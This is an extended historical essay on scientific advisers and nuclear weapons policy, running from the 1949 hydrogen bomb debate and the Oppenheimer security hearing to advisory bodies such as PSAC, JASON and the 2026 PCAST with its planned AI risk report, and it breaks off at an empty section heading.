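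The two statements are hard to reconcile. Galison and Bernstein point out that the minority's condition implied that the United States would need a Super if the Soviets had one, which the majority denied, and neither group answered the other. The members also did not explain why a programme they had supported for over two years had become intolerable once someone proposed to speed it up. The majority's "never" was less firm than it looked, because the same statement said that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records Oppenheimer's answers under questioning at the 1954 hearing that cost him his clearance. He said that the committee had told the Commission its opposition could not be permanent, but he conceded that the majority had opposed the programme itself and not just a crash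 effort.

### From the Commission to the president

The Commission normally decided for itself, after consulting the Defense Department, whether to develop a new type of weapon. This time the commissioners thought the consequences were too large and left the decision to Truman. Lilienthal (1949) sent him their views on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control, and to build the weapon if that failed and the military agreed. The committee's advice had therefore won a three-to-two majority in the Commission, but that majority no longer controlled the outcome.

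The individual opinions contain some of the best arguments for and against building the Super. Smyth, a physicist, wrote that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Lilienthal thought the Super would add nothing to American strength and would convince much of the world that the country was resigned to war. Dean replied that publicly renouncing it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly and shake Western Europe's confidence.

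Truman then heard from people who wanted the weapon. McMahon, in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, accused the advisers of inconsistency. He argued that if the Super could do no more than existing bombs, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was a wholly new order of weapon, its military value had to be decisive. He calculated that it would take 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one large Super might, and he saw no moral difference between the two. The advisers could have answered that extra destructive power is useful only against targets large enough to need it. McMahon himself put the areas of Moscow and Leningrad, the two largest Soviet cities, at about 120 and 110 square miles, though he also listed fleets, armies and groups of air bases as targets.

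On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that military considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral objections. But they had done less planning than this language suggests. Their chairman, Omar Bradley, had told the October meeting that the bomb's chief value would be psychological, and in mid-November a senior Pentagon official admitted that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it.

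Two days after the Joint Chiefs gave their advice, Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, urged Truman to proceed "with all possible expedition" and no longer mentioned going to Moscow first. He wrote that moral arguments were unlikely to dissuade "a government of atheists". The Commission had warned that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss reported that later studies put the number at many hundreds.

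Truman referred the matter to a Special Committee of the National Security Council, made up of Johnson, Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, who was by then Secretary of State. Acheson and Lilienthal had led the 1946 study of international control. Of the three, only Lilienthal still opposed the Super, but he signed the committee's recommendation despite his reservations. Truman accepted it on 31 January 1950 and announced, in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), that he had told the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

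His order was more limited than Strauss or McMahon had wanted. In a letter to Lilienthal, catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), he told the Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and to settle the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department. On the same day he ordered a review of national strategy, which produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. That paper quotes the recommendation for the review, which raised the question of whether a programme to test feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. It probably would. The advisers had already explained that nobody could establish feasibility without building and exploding the weapon, so ordering the Commission to investigate feasibility was nearly the same as ordering it to build one.

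The public announcement is weak evidence of the advisers' influence. They had recommended it and the Joint Chiefs had opposed it, but all five commissioners and McMahon had wanted one too, and a senator had already mentioned the weapon on television.

### The panel of 1952

The early designs did not work, and for a year Truman's 1950 order produced no usable weapon. In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design, and the Commission prepared a full test for 1 November 1952. The Pentagon wanted a greater effort, and acting Secretary of Defense Foster cited Truman's order in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* when he asked the Special Committee to re-evaluate the program.

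In April 1952 Acheson appointed five consultants to advise him on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, and the other members were Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, the president of Dartmouth College and the head of the Carnegie Endowment. According to the Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May, only as an illustration, that the United States and the Soviet Union might each promise not to test a hydrogen bomb. The United States could then check Soviet compliance without inspecting Soviet territory. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, objected that this would undercut the American position that inspection had to come first.

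The panel soon turned Bush's illustration into a recommendation to postpone the test. Its members argued that a successful explosion would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible and spur them to match it. The United States and its allies also had more large cities and industrial areas to lose. A test three days before a presidential election would commit a new president to a more dangerous world that he had no part in choosing. They thought a pause would do little harm because the American lead in atomic bombs was so large.

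Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, made the main case against the proposed ban. He expected the Soviets to use it to catch up in the laboratory and then break it. He also doubted that the United States would always be able to detect violations from a distance, and was sure the Soviets would refuse inspectors. In October Acheson and the new Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal at a National Security Council meeting, where Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it. Truman never saw the proposal, and the test took place on schedule, destroying an island in the Pacific.

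The same panel had more success with its final report, in January 1953, which recommended more openness with the American public about the arms race. The incoming president, Dwight Eisenhower, adopted that idea, and it influenced his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December. The panel had meant openness as a step toward disarmament, while Eisenhower treated it largely as an end in itself. Still, the advisers had enough standing with him to influence policy when their proposal did not require him to give up a weapon.

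### Why the advice failed

Critics at the time thought the scientists had exceeded their brief. Strauss told Truman that the Commission was competent to judge feasibility and cost but should leave strategy to the Defense Department and diplomacy to the State Department. Dean said the advisers were behaving like "a bunch of college professors". The moral language probably made them easier to dismiss, and McMahon wrote that horror had made them lose touch with common sense. But the Commission had asked them whether the country would use the weapon, so they could hardly have avoided the subject. Their case for restraint also depended on moral and political judgement, because the main finding of a purely technical report would have been that the bomb would probably work.

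Scientists who disagreed with the committee also influenced the decision. Lawrence, Alvarez and Teller had no formal role in it, and Alvarez spent part of the October meeting at the entrance to the Commission's building, watching who went in. But they gave McMahon and Strauss expert backing against the committee. They warned, for example, that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading expert on the light elements a Super would use. Karl Compton, who chaired the Pentagon's research board, wrote to Truman in favour of the weapon on the same day as the Commission's memorandum. Rabi later regretted that the committee's members had gone home after their meeting while the other side kept lobbying, although Oppenheimer lobbied as well.

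Strauss claimed that his memorandum had set off the debate, and he may have been right about its timing. It is harder to show that these scientists changed the outcome. The congressional joint committee had put an all-out effort to build the Super on its agenda in late September, before Strauss wrote or the Berkeley physicists came to Washington. The Soviet test and the generals might have been enough to bring about the same decision without the scientists.

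Truman is unlikely to have made up his mind about the hydrogen bomb before the advisers met. Galison and Bernstein think it had probably never come sharply to his attention before September 1949. By the end of January 1950, he seems to have had little doubt. His final meeting with the Special Committee lasted about seven minutes. A State Department official who was there recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

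This seems the best explanation of the three, because the Commission had conceded the point on which Truman's decision depended. Although most commissioners opposed the weapon, their memorandum of 9 November listed as an agreed premise that the Russians knew the ideas and could probably build a Super in about the time the Americans would need. The advisers therefore had to persuade Truman that the United States would be safe without a weapon that the Soviet Union might have. They gave that argument only a few sentences, and every military adviser who wrote to Truman rejected it.

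The advisers were overruled despite their formal standing, which fits one of the two explanations of the scientists' failures during the war, that only decision-makers reliably affect decisions. But Lawrence and Teller had no authority either, and they got what they asked for. In 1949, as in 1941, the government took the advice of the scientists who offered it a stronger weapon.

### Whether the Soviet Union would have held back

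Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch during the October meeting that if the United States did not build the Super, the Soviets would not either. In the more cautious official documents, the majority wrote only that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and Fermi and Rabi relied on a pledge that the United States could check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff held that an American decision to abstain would not stop anyone else.

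Sakharov is the best-known witness on whether American restraint would have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb. He joined the Soviet project in 1948, before Truman's order. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the project, understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have persuaded them to give it up. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and taken advantage of it. Sakharov had spent years campaigning for arms control, so he had no obvious reason to excuse American hawks. But in 1949 he was a junior physicist who didn't hear Stalin discuss policy, and he was writing decades later. The timing of the Soviet tests is consistent with his account. The Soviet Union exploded a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and its scientists seem to have learned nothing useful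 from the debris of the American test.

The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, defended the advisers on different grounds. He reports in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the bomb's opponents argued the United States could not hope to persuade others to forgo the weapon unless it held back first. His stronger argument does not depend on Soviet goodwill. If the Soviets had gone ahead, he reasoned, the United States would have detected their first test and could have caught up before it was in serious danger, with its atomic bombs as a deterrent in the meantime. In 1949 McMahon had already conceded that the blast of a full Super would give a test away, but he saw little use in detecting one if the United States was by then too far behind.

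Sakharov and York can both be right. If Sakharov was right, Oppenheimer's remark to Alvarez was wrong, and Stalin would not have matched an unconditional renunciation. Whether renunciation would have been dangerous depends on how quickly the United States could have caught up, and on whether a temporary Soviet lead would have frightened Western Europe, as Dean feared. York's case that the United States could have caught up quickly is fairly strong, because American designers went from a workable idea to a full test in about twenty months, but nobody can test whether Dean was right. The 1952 proposal carried less risk than the majority's 1949 proposal, since it asked only for a delay in testing, and the United States would have known if the Soviets tested first.

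### Khrushchev and Sakharov in 1961

At the Kremlin meeting of July 1961, Sakharov had no committee behind him, no statute entitled him to an answer, and his note reached Khrushchev after the decision. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev told him to make bombs and leave politics to the politicians, who were the specialists in it. Strauss had earlier written much the same thing about the competence of scientists, though more politely.

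The American procedure was better in several ways. Truman's advisers spoke before he decided and put their reasons and disagreements in writing, and he took nearly three months to decide. Khrushchev answered Sakharov within the day. Yet both leaders reasoned from what the rival power might do, and both went ahead. The American system didn't treat its dissenter better, either. Sakharov kept his secret work for another seven years, while Oppenheimer lost his clearance less than five years after his 1949 advice, and partly because of it.

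## The independence of advisers: who appoints them and who can dismiss them

The president appointed the members of the committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb, but for fixed terms, so they could oppose him for a while without losing their seats. Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge left when their terms ended in 1952.

Most scientific advisers have less protection than that, and they have to balance closeness to a leader against independence from him. A leader listens to someone he has chosen and trusts, often before officials have settled the options, but he can dismiss that person at will. A scientist with a secure post elsewhere risks little by disagreeing, but the leader has less reason to listen. How well advisers can combine closeness and independence depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them and who pays for their work.

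### Lindemann and Tizard

At the end of 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee on air defence, chaired by the British chemist Henry Tizard. The committee backed radar from the start and helped the Royal Air Force learn to use it before the war. The Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann joined in 1935, largely because his friend Winston Churchill pressed for it. He wanted the committee to give higher priority to other ideas, such as detecting aircraft by their heat and dropping mines on parachutes in front of bombers. After a year of quarrels two members resigned, and the ministry re-formed the committee without Lindemann.

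That was possible because Churchill held no office at the time. When he became prime minister in May 1940, he made Lindemann his personal scientific adviser, and Tizard resigned from his advisory post within weeks. In March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, told Churchill that bombing Germany's larger towns could make about a third of its people homeless. Tizard thought the estimate of destruction was five times too high and the physicist Patrick Blackett thought it was six times too high, but neither persuaded Churchill.

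The novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow made this case famous in lectures at Harvard, published as *Science and Government* (1961). He wrote that the survey of bomb damage after the war put the error at a factor of ten. He argued that a leader who cannot judge science should never depend on one scientist, least of all when secrecy keeps critics away. He called such a scientist's influence "court politics", because it depends on friendship with a powerful person. Snow wanted scientists at many levels of government, so that no one scientist could control what the leader heard.

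Historians have disputed much of Snow's account. The Air Ministry had ordered attacks on the morale of German civilians in February 1942, six weeks before Lindemann wrote, so his paper supported an existing policy, though it may have helped the bombers' advocates keep their aircraft. Tizard also objected to the arithmetic more than to the bombing of cities. Snow had been Tizard's friend, and R. V. Jones, a physicist who had worked with both Tizard and Lindemann, thought Snow was unfair to Lindemann.

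Jones had good reason to think so. In June 1940 he worked out that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets. Tizard doubted it, but Lindemann took the idea to Churchill, who ordered a search that found the beams. The next year Lindemann had an assistant examine photographs taken from British bombers. They showed that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. An adviser outside Churchill's circle would have struggled to get such an unwelcome finding to him so quickly.

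Snow's argument was sound, but he chose a weak example to support it. Because Lindemann was close to Churchill, his bad advice had as much influence as his good advice, and Churchill could not reliably tell them apart once the people who might have corrected Lindemann had lost their access.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

A committee of advisers gives a leader more than one opinion. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower moved an existing group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. He made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), his full-time science adviser. Most of the members worked at universities and served part-time. They had access to secret information and, through Killian, to the president.

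Until then Eisenhower had heard about nuclear testing mainly from Lewis Strauss, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a ban. Teller and Lawrence told him in 1957 that further tests would produce bombs almost free of fallout. In the spring of 1958 Killian's committee advised him that a halt to testing would favour the United States. Eisenhower proposed talks between Western and Soviet experts, who agreed that summer that a network of listening posts could detect most tests. He then announced a pause in American testing.

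This is a fairly good example of influence. Eisenhower already wanted an agreement, but he had not acted while the scientists around him said a ban would be harmful. The committee gave him a second technical opinion of equal standing. Its part in the 1963 treaty is harder to establish. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, strongly favoured a ban, but so did many people outside the government, and von Hippel's account of the treaty follows Pauling and Sakharov without mentioning the committee. The committee probably contributed most by making a test ban technically respectable inside the White House five years earlier.

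Committee members had secure jobs elsewhere, so they could oppose the president publicly without risking their livelihoods. Under Richard Nixon this became a problem for the committee. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and committee member, led a White House review that recommended against building a supersonic airliner. The administration kept the review private and continued with the project. Garwin then testified against the airliner in Congress, which ended its funding in 1971. Other government science advisers publicly criticised Nixon's missile defence plans.

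Early in 1973, just after his re-election, Nixon abolished the committee and the post of science adviser. He was cutting White House staff generally, but most accounts treat the advisers' public opposition as the main reason. Nixon's side of the argument has some merit, since a president will not speak freely to advisers who may testify against him. Garwin could reply that he also owed the public his opinion and did not need the confidential report to make his case.

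Garwin kept his job at IBM and his colleagues kept theirs at their universities, which made them independent as individuals, but their committee existed only as long as the president wanted it. Congress established a White House science office by law in 1976, but the advisory council that presidents use today is still created by executive order.

### JASON

JASON, a group of a few dozen academic scientists who have advised the Pentagon since 1960, is more independent of the leader. Its members choose new members and do most of their work in the summer. Government agencies pay for its studies through a contract with a non-profit organisation.

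In 1966 four members of the JASON group of scientific advisers, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied whether small nuclear weapons would be useful in Vietnam. Dyson recalled that the study began after he heard a well-connected official remark that it might help to use one now and then. Unlike the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, the four left out moral arguments and reasoned only as military planners. Their secret report of March 1967 found few targets worth a nuclear weapon, because enemy troops were scattered through forest. It also found that American bases, which were large and crowded, would be much better targets if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons.

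The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but no known document connects the report to a decision. President Johnson and his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had strong political reasons of their own to avoid nuclear weapons. When General William Westmoreland began planning for their possible use early in 1968, Johnson stopped him, apparently because he feared a wider war. The report may have given officials who were already opposed a better argument, but on present evidence it fails the test for influence, because the leaders probably intended to avoid nuclear weapons regardless.

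JASON has also had to defend its right to choose its members. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted JASON to admit members DARPA had picked. JASON refused and lost its DARPA contract, but another Pentagon office took the contract over. In 2019 that office's successor decided not to renew it, saying its needs had changed. Within weeks, the Department of Energy agency that maintains American nuclear weapons gave JASON a new contract. JASON survived both times because, unlike the President's Science Advisory Committee, it had more than one part of the government that wanted its work.

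The Pentagon's internal boards lack that protection. In 2026 the department merged two of them, the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, into one 33-member body. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth approved the latest appointments, according to *DOW Names New Science, Technology & Innovation Board Members* (Edwards, 2026).

### The President's council in 2026

Donald Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology by executive order in January 2025. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), allows up to 24 members. The president's science adviser and his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency co-chair the council. The president appoints the outside members, who serve without pay, and the order sets no fixed term for them. The co-chairs request any information the council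 needs from government departments. The council was due to lapse after two years unless the president extended it, which he did in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

The White House promised members from industry, academia and government in *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). When Trump named the first 13 members on 25 March 2026, the only one who worked at a university was John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics. The others included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. At least nine were billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*.

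Earlier councils looked quite different, although Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, and Scientific American counted Trump's first one differently.

| Council | Members counted | University scientists | Share | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 15 | 8 | 53% | Taylor |
| Trump, first term, without the chair | 13 | 7 | 54% | Scientific American |
| Biden, without the chairs | 28 | 19 | 68% | Scientific American |
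| Trump, second term, first appointments | 13 | 1 | 8% | Taylor |

The kind of industry member also changed. Most used to be chief technology officers or heads of research, and only two members of Trump's first council were chief executives. For example, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, is on the roster in PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), while the company's chief executive sits on the present council.

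The balance could still shift. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that Trump could add as many as 11 people, but the order counts the two co-chairs among the 24 members, which left nine places. Former Attorney General Pam Bondi took one of them in May. Guldogan (2026), citing Axios in *Trump appoints former Attorney General Bondi to White House AI panel*, reports that her job is to help coordinate between federal officials and the technology leaders on the council.

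### What the law requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972. Many of its members thought that the government's advisory committees duplicated one another and escaped proper oversight. Critics also complained that committees met behind closed doors and neglected the public interest, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010) recounts. The law sets several conditions:

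- A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do.
- Neither the official who appoints the members nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the advice. The text in GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013) calls for the committee's "independent judgment".
- Meetings must be open to the public, with some exceptions, and the government must announce them in advance.

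These rules also cover committees that a president creates by executive order, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (2011). Trump's order is less definite, referring to the law only "insofar as" it "may apply" to the council, wording that other presidents have also used.

Balance is hard to define. In *Fairly Balanced* (2008), the political scientist Mark Brown found that officials apply the rule with a double standard, judging members classed as experts by their professional competence and members classed as representatives by their political interests. The classification also affects scrutiny of conflicts of interest, because experts are meant to be appointed as temporary government employees, who go through a conflict-of-interest review that representatives do not. In 2004 GAO, the auditing office of Congress, criticised agencies for avoiding that category by appointing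 experts as "representatives" of their own fields.

Trump's order describes the outside members as both "distinguished individuals and representatives", so it does not settle whether to judge them by their expertise or by the balance of interests they represent. Huang easily qualifies as an expert on computer chips. But if the members represent interests, the group is hard to call balanced, because 12 of the first 13 came from business or investment.

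Courts have not agreed on whether they can enforce the rule. In the D.C. Circuit's 1989 case *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, consumer groups challenged the make-up of a food safety committee, and the three judges each reached a different conclusion. One thought that the groups had no right to sue and that the question was not for a court to decide. Another accepted that the committee was lawful, and the third dissented in part.

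In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and replaced them in about two days. In March 2026 a federal judge found that the new committee broke the balance rule and suspended Kennedy's appointments (Truthout, *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*). The court found that only about six of the 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines (Your Local Epidemiologist, *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*). The ruling may not last, since one appeal judge said at a hearing in October that he could not tell what authority the order rested on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

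Even if that ruling stands, a similar challenge to the president's science council would be harder to win. Federal laws tie insurance coverage to the vaccine committee's recommendations, so doctors and patients can show that a badly chosen committee harms them. The science council only gives advice, and few people could show that its membership had harmed them.

The law also does little to protect advisers from dismissal, because it regulates who sits on a committee but not how long they stay. Hundreds of federal science advisers have lost their positions since Trump returned to office, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026). The White House dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, despite their six-year appointments. One member said nobody gave a reason, according to Formosa Deportiva's *La administración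 Trump despide a toda la Junta Nacional de Ciencias*.

### The report on AI risk

At a meeting on 15 October 2026, a new White House task force on AI commissioned the council to write a report on the technology's risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

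There is a reasonable case for consulting a council of this kind. Private companies do most of the leading work on AI, and university researchers often cannot see the newest systems before release. Some of the executives are accomplished engineers. Three of the business members hold doctorates from MIT, and Brin, Huang and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to its announcement *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Trump is also more likely to listen to people he chose and already talks to. Evans said councils have always reflected the president's priorities, and that this one is about what he would have expected.

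Several members would be judging their own businesses. Meta trains general-purpose AI models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them, so a finding that AI needs strict controls could cost both companies a lot of money. These members do not need their unpaid seats, but their companies depend on the government for contracts and export licences, which a president can use to put pressure on them, in addition to the power to dismiss them. Many university scientists are similarly vulnerable because they rely on federal grants, though they rarely have a direct stake in the outcome.

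The members' expertise does not match the assignment very well either. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained in March that the council had no biologist, and biosecurity is now one of its subjects. The council can make up for some of this, because staff at a federally funded research centre largely write its reports and the order allows it to set up technical groups. The risk study is supposed to draw on outside experts, including Nobel laureates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. But David Sacks, the co-chair who is leading the study, told CBS News in September that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", as quoted in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He may be right, but he stated his view on the main question before the study began.

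In April 2024, members of the previous council discussed the recommendations in their AI report in public for nearly an hour and then approved them unanimously, according to FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*. That report was mostly about using AI in research, which is a much easier subject to agree on. An open discussion of the new report would at least let outsiders see which members disagreed and why. But much of the argument may happen in private, because subcommittees do most of the council's work and generally do not have to meet in public.

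The task force has 120 days from early October to finish its own report, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. It would need the council's findings by about the end of January 2027 to make much use of them. As of the end of October 2026, the council does not appear to have published anything on AI risk.

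## Security clearances and secrecy: who is allowed to advise

Anyone who advises on nuclear weapons needs access to secret information as well as a seat on a committee, and the government decides who gets that access. Officials who cannot dismiss an adviser may still be able to revoke the adviser's access.

### How a clearance works

A security clearance is official permission to see secret information. An American scientist can get one only if a government agency or contractor sponsors him for a particular job. He fills in a long form about his relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past conduct. Investigators check his answers and talk to people who know him. An official then decides whether giving him access is "clearly consistent" with national security, and counts any doubts against him.

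A security clearance only makes a scientist eligible to see classified information. The scientist must also have a "need to know" the particular information for their work, and the people who hold the information usually judge whether they do. A cleared physicist at one laboratory may therefore never see another laboratory's designs.

The agency can suspend a clearance as soon as it has doubts, and withdraw it after a review. The holder normally gets written reasons and can appeal, but only within the executive branch. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board that hears civil servants' appeals could not review the merits of a refusal.

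Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead automatically restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel for power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a secret document. The FBI had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who wanted access.

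The atomic scientists had campaigned for civilian control because, as von Hippel recounts, the younger ones feared that a rival bill would put even university research under military secrecy. Senator McMahon's early draft had a section titled "Dissemination of Information". After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, Congress toughened the section and renamed it "Control of Information". The scientists got their civilian commission, but with much tighter secrecy than they had wanted.

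Clearances make expert advice possible. Oppenheimer's committee could judge the hydrogen bomb in 1949 because its members knew the real designs. An outsider could have objected on moral grounds but could not have said whether the weapon would work.

Clearances also give officials power over their critics. Officials can tell an uncleared critic that he would think differently if he knew the facts, and a cleared critic often cannot give his reasons in public. In 1950 the Commission persuaded Scientific American to change Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. When the Soviet Union tested its partly thermonuclear device in 1953, American newspapers reported it as a true hydrogen bomb, and scientists who knew better could not correct them.

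### The Oppenheimer hearing

By 1953 Oppenheimer had left the advisory committee but still consulted for the Commission under a contract that ran until 30 June 1954. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, became the Commission's chairman in July 1953. In November William Borden, until recently the staff director of the congressional joint committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information while officials investigated the allegation.

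On 21 December Strauss told Oppenheimer that he could resign or answer charges, and he chose to answer them. Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, set out the charges in a letter. Most concerned Oppenheimer's ties to Communists before and during the war, including his brother and his former fiancée. Another concerned a conversation in early 1943, when his friend Haakon Chevalier told him that an engineer they knew could pass technical information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach and then gave security officers a false account of it. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's order, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

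The Commission had known about most of the older material in 1947, when it confirmed his clearance with Strauss's support.

The hearing began on 12 April 1954 and lasted nearly four weeks. Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, chaired a board of three. The Commission called it an inquiry, but its lawyer, Roger Robb, acted as a prosecutor, and Oppenheimer lacked the protections of a defendant. The board spent a week reading the FBI's file with Robb before the hearing opened. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, could not see the file and had no clearance, so he had to leave the room when the board discussed secret matters. Robb questioned Oppenheimer using transcripts of his 1943 interviews, which the defence had not seen. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and sending reports to Strauss.

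Edward Teller testified that he considered Oppenheimer loyal but would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. Rabi, who had signed the 1949 minority statement, thought the proceeding unnecessary. He told the board that Oppenheimer was a consultant, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period."

The board voted two to one on 27 May against restoring the clearance, with the chemist Ward Evans dissenting. All three members found Oppenheimer loyal, and the majority granted that he had been discreet with secrets. But Gray and the industrialist Thomas Morgan found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about using him again.

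On 29 June the Commission announced that it had voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access. Physics Today's *Decision* (1954) lists Strauss, Murray, Zuckert and Campbell against him and Henry Smyth for him. The majority cited his associations and defects of character, chiefly his lies to security officers, and said they had not relied on his opinions about the hydrogen bomb. Smyth, who had voted against the bomb in 1949, replied that years of surveillance had produced no evidence that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret.

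Oppenheimer's contract would have ended the next day. The Commission could have let it lapse, as Rabi had in effect suggested, and kept its secrets from him without a hearing. Strauss's side could reply that other agencies might still have used him, and that Senator Joseph McCarthy might have taken up the case if the administration had seemed to bury it. Eisenhower had also tightened the standard for clearances in April 1953, which gave officials a reason to reopen old files.

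Even so, Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb probably played a part. The charges included it, and the board's majority relied on it. The Atomic Energy Commission had cleared him in 1947 despite most of the other allegations.

In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's responsibilities, vacated the Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said that the Commission had used a flawed process that broke its own regulations, and that more evidence of bias had since emerged. Her order had no practical effect, as Oppenheimer had died in 1967, and an unfair process does not settle whether he deserved a clearance. The American Spectator's *The Undeserved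 Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a partisan attack on Granholm, says the Commission revoked his clearance "rightfully". That argument has some basis, since Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers, and many less famous people would have lost a clearance for it.

### Whether the case silenced other advisers

A government has good reason to choose whom it trusts with weapons designs, because it cannot take back a leaked secret and may never learn who leaked it. If officials had to prove disloyalty before refusing access, they would sometimes have to share designs with people they reasonably doubted. But the discretion to refuse access without proof also lets officials punish people for their opinions and call it a security matter, and outsiders who cannot see the security file cannot tell whether this has happened.

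Other scientists had similar trouble. The physicist Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon's Senate committee on the 1946 law and often criticised secrecy, regained his clearance in July 1954, but the Navy suspended it again in October. Von Hippel writes that scientists who favoured arms control came under heavy surveillance after 1950, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. The FBI's files on the Federation of American Scientists grew, and the organisation declined until 1970. This decline is weak evidence about the effect of the Oppenheimer case because the surveillance started four years before the hearing. Von Hippel also says scientists' influence had already faded once the public lost interest and they returned to their research.

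Senior advisers seem to have kept speaking out. Rabi, who had defended Oppenheimer at the hearing, continued to chair the Commission's advisory committee until 1956. Killian's committee supported a halt to nuclear tests in 1958. In 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, both government advisers, published an article in Scientific American on how an attacker could defeat the planned missile defences with decoys and other tricks. According to von Hippel, the article gave members of Congress an argument they could understand at a time when suburban voters were already protesting against nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. The Senate approved money for the first two sites only with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

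Bethe and Garwin were famous and had secure jobs, so their example is weak evidence of how a young physicist at a weapons laboratory would act. People who decide to keep quiet rarely leave a record of it. The hearing probably made some physicists more careful, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

### The Progressive case

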